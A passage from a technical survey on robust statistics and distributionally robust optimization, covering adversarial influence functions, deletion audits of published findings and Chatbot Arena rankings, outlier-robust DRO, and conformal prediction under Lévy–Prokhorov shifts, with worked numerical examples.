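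All monotone M-estimators of the centre therefore tie when no observation may move further than r, and a statistician can choose the one that best resists outliers without losing anything. The trade-off found by Lai and Bayraktar exists only if the adversary can save budget on some observations and spend it on others. They motivate their model with adversarial images, but attacks on images usually have a separate limit for each image, and under such a limit the trade-off disappears. (The limit does not apply to an estimator whose ψ falls back to zero. For Hampel's example on normal data, with the scale held fixed, the score is about 1.003.)

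The tie does not extend to regression, where moving an input changes both the size of the residual and how strongly that residual affects the weights. Bayraktar and Lai (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation*, extend the formula to regression and to estimating several parameters at once. The adversary must then choose which parameters to increase and which to decrease, because every change to the data affects all of them. When the centre and spread are estimated together, they again find a trade-off between adversarial robustness and robustness to outliers.

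### How robust training changes a fitted model

Deng, Dwork and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions*, use the term "adversarial influence function" for the effect of a defence. They define it as the derivative with respect to r, at r = 0, of the parameters θ_r that adversarial training produces at radius r. A large value means that preparing for attacks changes the model a lot, whether or not an attack occurs, while a large value of Lai and Bayraktar's function of the same name means that an attack on the data does a lot of harm.

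In linear regression with one input, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose y = wx + e, where e is symmetric noise. An adversary who may move x by r can raise the size of each residual from |e| to |e| + r|w|. Minimising the average square of this quantity gives, for small r, a weight that is closer to zero by

r E|e| / E[x²].

If w = 1, x has variance 1 and the normal noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, training at r = 0.1 lowers the weight from 1 to about 0.96. The weight shrinks more when the noise is larger, because an adversary adds more to the squared error when the residual is already large.

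Deng and colleagues also measure the "adversarial cost", the increase in loss on unaltered data. The gradient of that loss is zero at the original parameters, so the increase grows with r² for small r. In the example, the loss rises by only about 0.6%. The general formula involves H⁻¹, as Koh and Liang's does, and requires a similar assumption about the minimum. A developer can use it to estimate the increase without carrying out adversarial training, but only for small radii.

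Deng and colleagues consider a model that uses m of 100 features, all of which have random effects on y. If all variances are 1, the cost is roughly proportional to m(101 − m). The cost with 50 features is nearly three times the cost with 10, and about 25 times the cost with all 100. They conclude that a larger model does not necessarily have a lower cost.

That conclusion depends on how they set the radius. They make it a fixed fraction of the average length of the input vector, so the radius grows when the model uses more features, which produces the factor m. With the same Euclidean radius for every model, the cost is proportional to 101 − m, so it always falls as m grows.

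They also consider an adversary with an averaged budget, like Lai and Bayraktar's. In their formula this adversary alters only the training example with the steepest loss, and they infer that for exponents above 1 the influence shrinks as the training set grows. But the Hölder calculation shows that above 1 an adversary does better by spreading the budget over many examples, so the inference does not hold in general.

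### How few deletions change a conclusion

Economists and statisticians have used influence functions to check published findings. In 2020 Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager asked how small a share of a data set one must delete to overturn its main conclusion. Trying every subset is impossible, since 1,000 observations have more than 10²³ subsets of ten. They used influence functions to estimate how deleting each observation would change the quantity of interest, then added up the largest changes that would weaken the conclusion until the total was predicted to overturn it. To check the prediction, they refit the model without those observations.

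One study of small loans in Mexico, covering about 16,500 households, estimated a slightly negative effect on business profits that was not statistically significant. Deleting a single household made the estimate positive, and deleting 15, or less than 0.1% of the sample, made it positive and statistically significant. Other findings tested this way withstood much larger deletions.

A large sample does not protect against this. Suppose a million normal observations have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean is ten standard errors above zero, too far to attribute to chance. But the observations add up to only 10,000, and the largest 3,300 average about 3, so deleting this 0.33% of the data makes the mean negative. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, but the share one must delete to change the sign stays about the same, because it depends on the ratio of the mean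 to the standard deviation.

A conclusion can therefore fail the audit and still be true. In the example, the true mean could be 0.01, and no honest process deletes only the largest values. Broderick and colleagues worry more about samples that differ slightly from the population of interest, as when a survey misses some kinds of household. If the missing share could be as large as the share whose removal reverses the result, readers should be cautious about applying the result elsewhere. If removing a small set and refitting reverses the conclusion, the conclusion is sensitive. But as with attacks on classifiers, a failed search proves little, because the approximation can overlook sets whose members matter only in combination.

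In 2025 Jenny Huang, Yunyi Shen, Dennis Wei and Broderick applied the audit to rankings of language models. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings by assuming that model A beats model B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))),

where a and b are their ratings. Fitting the ratings is a form of logistic regression, so the usual influence formula applies, with votes as the data points. Deleting two of about 57,000 votes, or 0.0035%, was enough to change which model ranked first. On MT-Bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written questions, it took 83 deletions, a few per cent of a much smaller data set.

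A single vote has bounded influence in this rating model, because the difference between the outcome and its predicted probability is never more than 1. The most damaging votes are upsets, where a highly rated model loses to a weak one. Deleting two such votes could reverse the order of the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, only because their ratings were almost equal. The ratings hardly moved, so the reversal doesn't matter to a reader who treats the two models as tied, but anyone who cares about first place is relying on two people's votes. Adding a vote has roughly the opposite effect of deleting it, so a company with a model just below the top could gain first place with very few false votes.

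## Correcting past errors and guarding against future ones, 2018 to 2025

An audit by deletion sets the weights of a few observations to zero after a model has been fitted. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) accounts for such changes during the fitting. The analyst defines a ball of distributions around the observed one and picks the model whose highest expected loss across the ball is smallest. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They trace the term "distributional robustness" to Huber's 1981 book on robust statistics. DRO and robust statistics often treat outliers in opposite ways, despite sharing the term.

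### Two games

In their survey, Blanchet and colleagues explain the difference by the order of moves. In robust statistics the opponent moves first and replaces the true distribution P with a nearby F. The statistician sees a sample F_n from F and answers with an estimate T(F_n), whose risk R still counts under P:

max over F near P, min over T: E_F[R(T(F_n))].

In DRO the statistician sees clean data and commits to a model θ. The opponent then changes the world in which the model has to work:

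min over θ, max over Q near F_n: E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)].

Blanchet and colleagues take the statistician's second move as a reason for optimism. They consider all the distributions that the data might have followed before the corruption, and choose the one that gives the lowest loss, together with the model:

min over θ, min over Q near F_n: E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)].

Least trimmed squares, mentioned earlier, is a method of this kind.

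But Huber judged estimators by a min-max criterion, fixing ψ and letting the opponent answer with the worst H, so "optimistic" describes his approach poorly. (The order made no difference to the result in his problem, because neither side could gain by changing its choice.) The survey itself measures efficiency under contamination this way, as an estimator's largest risk over all allowed contaminations.

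Taken literally, the max-min game is also too easy. If P is fixed and the statistician chooses the rule T after the opponent moves, the best rule ignores the data and returns the right answer for P. Estimation becomes a real problem only when a single rule must work for many possible P and F, which makes the game min-max again. Blanchet and colleagues claim only that robust statistics is "closer to" a max-min game.

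Huber's estimate does have an optimistic form, however. His loss satisfies

ρ(t) = min over a: (t − a)²/2 + k|a|.

In this form, the statistician may repair each observation by moving it a distance |a|, with a penalty of k per unit. For a residual smaller than k, the penalty exceeds the reduction in loss, so the observation is left alone. A larger residual is shortened until it equals k. The same estimator therefore has a pessimistic, worst-case guarantee but is calculated optimistically, by choosing the most favorable repairs. A more dependable difference between the fields is that robust statistics measures loss under the clean distribution, while DRO measures it under the distorted one.

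### Nine zeros and a ten

In a sample of nine zeros and one 10, the mean is 1 and the median is 0. Huber's estimate with k = 1.14, for data with a standard deviation of 1, is 0.13. The repair form gives the same value by replacing the 10 with 1.27 and taking the mean.

If an opponent can reweight the ten numbers in any way and the loss is squared distance, the opponent will put all the weight on whichever value is further from the estimate. The best estimate is therefore 5, halfway between the two values.

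A weaker opponent may not give any number a weight above 1/9, which amounts to deleting a tenth of the total weight. In the worst case, the 10 gets a weight of 1/9 and the zeros share the other 8/9, which moves the best estimate away from the median, to 1.11. An optimistic statistician choosing from the same ball of distributions gives the 10 no weight and gets 0, which is the median.

An opponent who moves the numbers instead of reweighting them can have no effect at all. Suppose the opponent may choose any distribution within 2-Wasserstein distance r, which limits the root of the average squared move. By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square distance from θ can grow by at most r, and the opponent achieves this by stretching every distance in the same proportion. The worst-case loss is therefore

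(√(average of (x_i − θ)²) + r)².

The survey gives the corresponding formula for regression, where r multiplies the size of the weights, which favours smaller ones. Here r adds the same amount for every θ, so the best estimate is the mean, 1, for any radius.

Adversarial training limits each move separately. If every number may move by at most r, the loss on x becomes (|x − θ| + r)², and for θ between 0 and 10 the total is

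9(θ + r)² + (10 − θ + r)².

This is smallest at θ = 1 − 0.8r. The estimate falls from the mean at r = 0 to the median at r = 1.25 and stays there for larger r. It may look as if adversarial training also protects against outliers, but replacing the 10 with 1,000 shows otherwise:

| Method | Nine zeros and 10 | Nine zeros and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 100 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Huber's estimate, k = 1.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
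| Worst case over every reweighting | 5 | 500 |
| Worst case, no weight above 1/9 | 1.11 | 111 |
| Best case, no weight above 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2-Wasserstein ball, any radius | 1 | 100 |
| Adversarial training, r = 1 | 0.2 | 99.2 |

When the sample includes the value 1,000, adversarial training gives an estimate of 100 − 0.8r, which reaches the median only at r = 125. For any fixed r, a single large enough outlier can move the estimate arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point is 1/n.

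### Adversarial training as an M-estimator

The reason is visible in the loss. Write t for the residual x − θ and expand the square:

(|t| + r)² = t² + 2r|t| + r².

Adversarial training here minimises a mixture of the mean's loss and the median's loss, and r sets the proportions. Half the derivative gives

ψ(t) = t + r·sign(t),

the residual plus r times its sign. The median's part of ψ is bounded, but the mean's part is not, and the mean's part dominates for large residuals.

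The influence function is ψ divided by its average slope. The jump of 2r at zero adds 2r times the density of the data at the centre to that slope, so for standard normal data the divisor is 1 + 0.80r. At r = 1, an observation three standard deviations out has an influence of 4/1.80 = 2.2, compared with 3 for the mean. At 100 standard deviations, the influence is 56, compared with 100 for the mean. The training roughly halves the influence of a distant outlier but leaves it unbounded.

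The jump at zero also makes the local-shift sensitivity infinite. By the two classical measures for a single observation, this estimator therefore shares the mean's weakness to outliers and the median's weakness to small shifts in data near the centre. Its variance on clean normal data at r = 1 is about 11% higher than the mean's.

Adversarial training can still be a reasonable solution to its own problem, which is to minimise the loss on numbers that an opponent will move later. But if the clean distribution is normal, the centre is the best answer for every r, and preparing for the attack only makes the estimate of that centre less precise. In regression and classification, however, the best model depends on r, as with the 100 weak features that a classifier should ignore under attack.

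### An outlier or a neglected group

DRO and robust statistics conflict most directly over reweighting. Many DRO methods use a φ-divergence, a measure based on the ratio of new to old weights, to limit how much an opponent may change the weights. According to the survey, for a small ball this is nearly the same as adding a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses to their average. The opponent raises each point's weight in proportion to how far its loss exceeds the average. In the sample with the 10 and an estimate of 1, the loss is 1 for each zero and 81 for the 10, with an average of 9. For every 8 units of weight the opponent takes from each zero, it adds 72 to the 10, the point that trimming would delete.

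The right treatment depends on what the 10 represents. If it is a typing error, an estimate of 5 is absurd. If the numbers are instead the needs of ten people who must share one setting, the mean gives nine people a loss of 1 and the tenth a loss of 81, while a setting of 5 gives everyone a loss of 25. Someone who cares most about the worst-off person would choose 5.

In 2018, Tatsunori Hashimoto, Megha Srivastava, Hongseok Namkoong and Percy Liang addressed this second kind of case, aiming to protect minority groups when the developer does not know who belongs to them. If a group's share of the population is at least a, its distribution is a reweighting of the whole in which no weight grows by more than a factor of 1/a. A model with a low worst-case loss over all such reweightings therefore has a low average loss for every such group.

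"Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization" (2018) describes a feedback loop. People whom a system serves badly stop using it, so the next round of training data contains fewer of them and the next model serves them even worse. In simulations where ordinary training made the gap between groups grow over time, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) kept it from growing. In a test of an autocomplete system with people typing in different varieties of English, DRO also made the minority group more satisfied.

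Runtian Zhai, Chen Dan, Zico Kolter and Pradeep Ravikumar found in 2021 that DRO often performed poorly and erratically on real data, and blamed outliers. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, DRO did better after they removed examples with persistently high losses, and worse again after they flipped some of the labels. Their remedy, DORO, sets aside the share ε of examples with the highest losses and then applies DRO to the rest. They reported that DORO gave better and more stable results than plain DRO for the worst-served groups in tests on COMPAS, photographs of celebrities and online comments.

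DORO relies on false examples having higher losses than the minority and on a suitable choice of ε. Suppose a dataset contains 89 zeros, ten 10s that represent a real minority, and one mistyped value of 1,000. The mean is 11. DRO that guards every group of at least 10% gives 100, which is far from every value in the data. If DORO sets aside 1% of the data, it discards the 1,000 and gives 5, midway between the two groups. If it sets aside 15%, it also discards the minority and gives 0. A developer who does not know the size of the minority or the number of errors cannot tell from the losses alone whether DORO has discarded only the error or the minority as well.

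Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that the guarantees for DORO apply to the exact minimiser of its objective, and that nobody has proved that the training algorithm comes close to that minimiser. They add that the guarantees rest on unusual assumptions and do not reduce to the standard results of robust statistics when there is no distribution shift.

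### Estimators that repair the data

Optimistic problems can reproduce several classical estimators. Nan Jiang and Weijun Xie obtained the median from squared loss by choosing the set of weights carefully. As Blanchet and colleagues' survey presents it, their estimator solves

min over θ, min over w: Σ w_i(x_i − θ)², subject to Σ 1/w_i = n².

The weights must be positive but need not add up to 1. Write d_i for |x_i − θ|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

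(Σ d_i)² ≤ (Σ w_i d_i²)(Σ 1/w_i) = n² Σ w_i d_i².

The smallest possible value of the inner sum is therefore (Σ d_i / n)², the square of the average absolute distance, and the median is the θ that minimises it. The statistician reaches this value by giving each observation a weight inversely proportional to its distance. In the sample of nine zeros and a 10, the weights at θ = 1 are 0.18 for each zero and 0.02 for the 10. Jiang and Xie recover other estimators in the same way, including the least median of squares.

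Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, are not persuaded that this explains robustness. They call the optimistic problem "antithetical to a robust formulation" and object that its protection rests on its resemblance to estimators already known to be robust. The constraint on the weights supports their objection, since it is hard to see why anyone would choose it without the median in mind.

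The survey does give one optimistic estimator with its own guarantee. The clean data must have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and the contaminated distribution must lie within total variation ε of the clean one. The statistician minimises squared loss over θ and over resilient distributions (those whose means barely move after small deletions) within a total variation distance of about 2ε from the sample. The error is of order ε√log(1/ε) + √(d/n), the best possible rate. But any resilient set of the right size has a mean close to the true one, as shown earlier. The guarantee therefore comes from resilience, and minimising the loss is only one way to choose among candidates that are all good enough.

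In *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) repair the data by moving observations. Moving an observation a distance D has a transport cost of D^q, with q between 0 and 1, and the average cost must stay within a set limit. Because q is below 1, one long move costs less than several short moves covering the same total distance. When they estimate a centre with absolute distance as the loss, the lowest-cost repair moves the furthest observations all the way to the estimate and leaves the rest in place. If the cost instead grows as the square of the distance, the repair moves good and bad points alike, and in their illustration the fitted line is wrong.

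For the nine zeros and a 10, with q = 0.5, moving the 10 to 0 repairs the sample completely and takes a budget of √10/10, or about 0.32 averaged over the ten points. A budget of 3 is far too large, because every estimate from 0 to 10 then fits some repaired version of the data perfectly. Blanchet and colleagues choose the budget by cross-validation, trying several and keeping the one that predicts held-out data best. Their main theorems describe which points move and how to compute the estimate, but do not bound its error under contamination.

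Their experiments used nearly 2,000 lists of US stock option prices that a financial data company had identified as containing serious outliers. They fitted a smooth surface to implied volatility, the size of future price swings inferred from an option's price. The average percentage error on held-out options was 29.4% with ordinary smoothing, 23.6% when they deleted outliers before smoothing, and 22.5% with their method at a fixed budget. Most of the improvement therefore came from handling outliers at all, and a small part from handling them during the fitting rather than beforehand. The held-out options came from the same contaminated lists, so even a perfect surface would have shown some error.

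In a second experiment, they multiplied some German index option prices by ten and compared a neural network with and without their repair, averaging over three runs. The repair reduced the percentage error only from 6.1% to 6.0% when 20% of the prices were altered, but from 11.5% to 9.7% when 40% were.

### What counts as an outlier

Chan and colleagues look for the cause of the conflict in the statistician's assumptions about the clean data. They use DRO's ball as a confidence set, which should contain the true distribution with high probability even though an opponent has changed up to a share ε of that distribution's mass. They require the probability that the ball misses the true distribution to fall faster than e^(−cn) as the sample size n grows, where the statistician chooses c.

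Their set keeps a candidate distribution if changing at most a share ε of it can produce a distribution under which the observed sample is not too surprising. They measure surprise by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a limit c that allows samples with a probability of roughly e^(−cn) or more. They prove that any confidence set that meets the requirement and varies continuously with the data must contain this one, so a smaller set would either fail the requirement or jump in response to tiny changes in the data.

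If the clean distribution can be anything, even this smallest set includes the observed distribution with a share ε moved to any point, so the worst-case squared loss is infinite. No outlier can be dismissed either, because some candidate distribution makes it ordinary, and so DRO ends up emphasising outliers.

Chan and colleagues then assume that the clean distribution has a known symmetric shape, such as the normal with a known spread, and that only its centre is unknown. The proof also requires the logarithm of the density to be concave. These assumptions rule out the strange candidates. Among intervals of fixed width around a continuous estimator, the shortest that meet the requirement are centred on a version of Huber's estimate. With no contamination and normal data, that estimate becomes the mean. If the probability of missing the centre only has to go to zero, at no particular rate,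 the median is the best choice. In that case, for normal data at ε = 0.1, the interval extends 0.25 standard deviations to each side of the median, which equals the median's worst shift under total variation contamination.

A faster rate requires a wider interval. At ε = 0.1 and c = 0.43, the interval has to extend two standard deviations to each side. This rate is a severe requirement, since with 100 observations it allows a failure probability of about e^(−43). Above c = 0.51, no finite interval is enough, because the chance that half the sample is false is roughly e^(−0.51n) when each observation is false with probability 0.1, and nobody can then tell the false half from the true one.

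In the example with c = 0.43, the smallest set for the worst possible sample consists of two pieces, from −2 to −0.83 and from 0.83 to 2. Huber's interval also includes the gap between them. But the smallest set is generally hard to compute, and for continuous data it must be enlarged slightly to meet the requirement.

This account explains the conflict well when both methods use contaminated data, but it does not cover cases where the data distribution changes after fitting. Even someone who knows the exact shape of the clean distribution may need to prepare for a different distribution later.

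### Contaminated training data and a later shift

Li and colleagues treat the two problems as separate stages. An adaptive adversary first replaces a share ε of the training data. After fitting, the features may shift to any distribution within Wasserstein distance r of the clean one, while the labels stay the same. They aim to minimise the worst expected loss after the shift. The problem reduces to ordinary learning from contaminated data when r = 0 and to ordinary DRO when ε = 0. They show that an earlier method, which put both kinds of error into one neighbourhood, does not reduce to the ordinary contaminated-data problem as its shift radius goes to zero. It instead approaches a pessimistic reweighting problem like the one that gave 1.11 above.

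Their method requires a loss that is convex in the linear score w·x and whose slope never exceeds some ζ. Absolute, Huber and logistic losses all qualify. For these losses, earlier work had shown that the worst case over the shift equals

E_P[ℓ(w, z)] + rζ‖w‖.

The later shift has become a penalty on large weights, and only the average loss under P still depends on the contaminated data. When the task is to estimate a centre and the loss is absolute distance, even the penalty has no effect. The worst case is the average distance plus r, so the median is the best estimate for every r and the conflict disappears. Squared loss does not qualify, because moving a tiny mass m a distance D uses mD of a fixed budget but adds about mD² to the loss, which can therefore grow without limit.

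In regression, bounding the slope of the loss is not enough protection. Each example contributes its feature vector times a bounded number to the average gradient, so a false example with huge features can still dominate the average. Li and colleagues therefore replace the average with a robust estimate of the mean, like the filters from 2016. This is difficult because the multipliers change at every step and depend on earlier steps, which the false data have influenced. Li and colleagues prove that stable clean feature vectors remain stable after multiplication by any bounded numbers, so the robust estimate works at every step.

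For d features whose variance is at most σ² in every direction, the method needs on the order of d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. With high probability its worst-case loss is then within order

‖w*‖σζ√ε

of the best possible, where w* is the best weight vector. The labels can follow any distribution. The bound does not grow with the number of features for a given w*, but more data will not reduce it, and at realistic values it may promise little. With logistic loss, σ = 1, ‖w*‖ = 2 and 1% contamination, it is 0.2 times an unspecified constant. A model that ignores its inputs and gives both classes a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, so with a constant above 3.5 the guarantee would allow a result no better than that.

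## Models that allow both large and small errors, 2022 to 2025

Li and colleagues model gross errors in the training data and small shifts in deployment. Both kinds of error can also affect the same data, as when a clerk mistypes one entry in a list of heights measured with a slightly inaccurate tape. Hampel's neighbourhoods of 1971 allow for this with a single limit on both kinds. Work from 2022 onwards uses separate limits, ε for the share of gross errors and r for the size of the small shifts.

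### Move every point, then replace a few

For a given r, the Lévy–Prokhorov distance between P and Q is the least share of mass that has to travel further than r:

LP_r(P, Q) = the smallest value of Pr[‖A − C‖ > r] over all couplings,

where A follows P and C follows Q. The Lévy–Prokhorov ball around P contains every Q for which this share is at most ε. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, prove that the ball contains exactly the distributions an opponent can reach from P in two steps. The opponent first moves every point by at most r, then replaces at most a share ε of the points with arbitrary values.

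One half of the proof shows that the result of the two steps is always inside the ball. Let A be a point's original position, B its position after the first step, and C its final position. A and B are at most r apart, and C differs from B with probability at most ε. The probability that A and C are more than r apart is therefore at most ε.

For the other half, take any Q in the ball and the coupling that minimizes the probability that A and C are more than r apart. Let B equal C when C is within r of A, and A otherwise. B is always within r of A, so the first step can produce it. B differs from C only when A and C are more than r apart, which happens with probability at most ε, so the second step can turn B into C.

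When r = 0, only the second step remains, and the ball is the total variation neighbourhood of robust statistics. The ball reduces to the W∞ ball used in adversarial risk when ε = 0, since this leaves only the first step. Aolaritei and colleagues credit Amine Bennouna and Bart Van Parys with an equivalent result from 2022.

Suppose the tape measure adds 0.1 cm to all ten heights and the clerk then types 288.1 for 188.1. The smallest ε that accounts for the difference between the true and recorded lists depends on r:

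| r, in cm | Smallest ε |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 1 |
| From 0.1 to just below 100.1 | 0.1 |
| 100.1 or more | 0 |

The first row corresponds to total variation distance and the last to W∞. By either measure, the recorded list looks very different from the true one. The middle row gives the natural description, which is a small error everywhere and one false entry.

The proof's intermediate list differs from the actual measurements. It leaves the tallest person at 188, although the tape measure gave 188.1, because the final value is too far away to count as a small move. The recorded list is the same in both cases.

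The effects of the two steps can add up. An opponent who may move every height by 2 cm and then replace one can first raise all the heights, which lifts the median from 172 cm to 174 cm. Replacing the shortest person's height, now 160 cm, with a huge value then lifts the median to 176.5 cm.

If labels stay fixed in the first step of the decomposition, that step can raise a classifier's error rate to the adversarial risk at radius r. Replacing a share ε of the inputs can then add at most ε. In the two-class example with 100 weak features, the adversarial risk at r = 0.1 was 15.9%. If a tenth of the inputs can also be replaced with anything, the worst error rate is 25.9%.

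### Prediction sets that allow for both errors

Aolaritei and colleagues apply the decomposition to conformal prediction, a method that predicts a set of labels instead of a single one. A score s(x, y) measures how poorly label y fits input x. One such score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to y. The developer scores the correct labels of n calibration examples that the model was not trained on. To include the correct label at least 90% of the time, the developer sets a cut-off at roughly the 90th percentile of these scores. The prediction set for a new input contains every label with a score at or below the cut-off.

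This guarantee needs no assumption about the model, but it requires the new example to come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. A shift in a photograph's many pixel values is hard to analyse directly, but each score is a single number. If the score changes by at most L for each unit that the data move, a shift with limits r and ε in the data becomes a shift with limits Lr and ε in the scores.

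Write F(q) for the share of calibration scores that are at most q, and measure r in units of the score. The worst cases over the ball are then

worst β-quantile = (β + ε)-quantile + r,

worst coverage at cut-off q = F(q − r) − ε.

The opponent reaches them, or comes arbitrarily close, by shifting every score up by r and then moving a share ε of the scores from below the cut-off to above it. The same formulas apply to the ten heights, eight of which are at most 180 cm. With r = 2 and ε = 0.1, the opponent can lower the share of heights that are at most 180 cm from 0.8 to F(178) − 0.1 = 0.6.

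To guarantee 90% coverage when ε = 0.05, the developer sets the cut-off at the 95th percentile instead of the 90th and adds r. With 1,000 calibration examples, the theorem then guarantees coverage of at least 950/1,001 − 0.05, or 89.9%, and a slightly higher cut-off restores the 90%. If ε exceeds 0.1, the opponent can give more than a tenth of the correct labels arbitrarily high scores, so no finite cut-off can guarantee 90% coverage.

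Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on ImageNet, adding random noise to every pixel and changing between 1% and 5% of the test labels. Ordinary conformal prediction fell further below 90% coverage as the changes grew. Their method stayed valid throughout, as did an older method that limits how much the weights of the data may change. The two robust methods gave prediction sets of similar size on ImageNet, but the new method's sets were much smaller on MNIST.

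These tests do not fully check the theorem. Estimates of L, the largest rate at which the score can change, were too high to be useful, so Aolaritei and colleagues set L to 2, a value that worked in practice. An attacker who looks for directions in which the score changes faster than this could break the guarantee. The tests also used random noise, and the earlier comparison of noise with attacks suggests that random noise is a much easier test than an attack.

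The third data set, iWildCam, contains photographs of animals from automatic cameras. The test photographs came from cameras in new places, with different lighting, vegetation and animals. Many combinations of r and ε gave 90% coverage, and the smallest sets that did so contained about 7 of the 182 possible classes. Aolaritei and colleagues used the labelled test photographs to find these combinations, and they leave automatic ways of choosing r and ε to future work. A developer without labels from the new cameras could not find the combinations this way.

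### Estimation when the average move is limited

In robust estimation, the training data can contain the same combination of errors. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) lets an adversary replace a share ε of the sample and move the remaining points by at most r on average.

Unlike the W∞ limit, an average budget allows a few gross errors, because the adversary can concentrate the budget on a few points. In a large sample with a budget of r = 0.01 standard deviations, the adversary can move one observation in a thousand by ten standard deviations. At most a share t of the points can move further than r/t, since otherwise the average move would exceed r.

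Such moves do little harm to the sample mean, but they can cause errors in the filters from 2016, which rely on the variance. For example, with a million observations, variance 1 and r = 0.01, the adversary can move one observation up by 5,000 and another down by 5,000. The average distance moved is exactly 0.01 and the mean stays the same, but the variance rises from 1 to about 51.

Nietert and colleagues estimate the whole distribution as well as its mean. They project the estimate and the true distribution onto k directions, much as a shadow reduces a solid object to two dimensions, and measure the Wasserstein distance between the projections. The error is the largest such distance over all choices of k directions. With k = 1 the task is about as hard as estimating the mean, and with k = d it covers the full distribution. If the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction, the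 error of their method is of order

√(εk) + r + sampling error.

The first term arises because the adversary can remove some clean data unnoticed, as in mean estimation. Total variance in k directions can be as large as k, so a fraction ε of the clean data may lie √(k/ε) from the centre. Moving that fraction contributes ε × √(k/ε) = √(εk) to the Wasserstein distance. The second term arises when the adversary shifts every point by r in the same direction.

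No estimator can avoid errors of these orders, even with unlimited data. Ignoring constants, if ε = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the two terms add up to 0.2 for k = 1 and 1.1 for k = 100. The small errors contribute the same amount in both cases.

Sampling error shrinks like n^(−1/2) for k up to 2 and like n^(−1/k) for larger k, apart from logarithmic factors. For k = 10, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many observations. Most of this slowness is unavoidable even with clean data, because the full shape of a distribution is hard to learn in many dimensions.

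The ideal procedure would delete a small share of the data so that the rest came as close as possible to a distribution with variance at most 1 in every direction. That problem is intractable, so the algorithm, called W2Project, uses the total excess variance instead:

1. Find all the directions in which the variance exceeds a threshold.
2. Add up the excess over these directions. If the total is small enough, return the remaining data.
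3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean within these directions.
4. Among the furthest points, delete some at random, with higher probabilities for those further out, and return to step 1.

The 2016 filter uses only the direction with the largest variance, which is enough for estimating a mean. W2Project uses all the suspicious directions together because errors spread over many of them can add up in a projection. Its published constants are better suited to the proof than to practical use. For example, with ε = 0.01, it stops deleting points once the total excess variance falls below 100 million, even if r is zero.

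### A stronger adversary and an older algorithm

Nietert and colleagues left open whether a fast algorithm could do better on data with thinner tails. For normal data with variance 1 in every direction, the best error in estimating the mean should be about ε + r instead of √ε + r. They suspected that computational obstacles might prevent a fast algorithm from achieving this error.

Pittas and Pensia (2024) showed in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* that such obstacles do not arise. Filters from 2016 and later achieve an error of order ε√log(1/ε) + r with no change except a larger value for one parameter. At ε = r = 0.01, leaving out constants, this error is 0.03, compared with 0.11 for √ε + r.

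The reason is that most of the moved data still look normal to the filter. Set aside the share ε of points that moved furthest. Every remaining point moved by at most r/ε, so the average squared move among them is of order

(r/ε) × r = r²/ε.

This matches the extra variance that the stability condition allows when the mean may be off by r. The adversary has made the sample as a whole unstable, but a large part of it is still stable. The filter can treat the rest as outliers, as in the example where two observations were moved by 5,000.

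Pittas and Pensia also allow a stronger adversary, whose average move must be at most r in each direction. The total length of a move can then be up to √d times as large. Suppose the adversary adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.01 to every coordinate in 10,000 dimensions. Each point moves a total distance of about 1, but its average move in any one direction is only about 0.008. A bound based on total length allows an error of order 1, while their bound allows only 0.01 for the small errors.

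This makes the proof harder, because the points that moved furthest in one direction may hardly have moved in another. Pittas and Pensia need a single large subset that behaves well in every direction. They set up a game in which one player chooses the subset, represented by weights, and the other chooses the direction. They enlarge the set of directions to make the problem convex, so the order of moves makes no difference. Therefore, if there are good weights for each direction, there is a single choice of weights that works for all of them.

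The theorem requires ε to be below some small constant, and the bound for normal data requires a known covariance. Under these conditions, the estimation error when the data contain both large and small errors is at most a constant multiple of the sum of the estimation errors from each kind alone. Estimating a mean with one of these filters already protects against small errors in the data, even when they affect every observation.

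### Decisions from data with both errors

Wasserstein DRO selects the model with the smallest worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball around the observed data. The ball has to be large enough to include the clean distribution. If the clerk types 1880 for 188, the clean list is 169.2 cm away in Wasserstein distance, and a model chosen to withstand average shifts of that size would be useless.

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, therefore measure the distance after replacing the most troublesome share ε. If the tape measure also adds 0.1 cm to every height, this distance is only 0.09 cm at ε = 0.1, because the false entry no longer counts. Their method solves

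min over θ, max over Q: E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)],

where Q must lie within this new distance r of the observed data and must also be a plausible clean distribution, for example one with variance at most 1 in every direction.

The method's protection against outliers depends heavily on the limit on variance. In the earlier sample of nine zeros and 1,000, an opponent who could put a tenth of the weight anywhere would make the worst squared loss infinite. With the variance limited to 1 and r = 0, the opponent can move that tenth at most 3.3 from zero in either direction. The worst cases on the two sides balance, so the best estimate is 0. The method is pessimistic, yet it ignores the outlier, because no plausible clean distribution puts a tenth of its weight at 1,000. An analyst who set the limit at 100,000 would lose this protection.

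Although the method has the form of DRO, Nietert and colleagues measure its loss under the clean distribution, as robust statistics does. Suppose that the best model's loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit. The expected loss of the chosen model then exceeds that of the best model by an amount of order

L(r + √(dε)),

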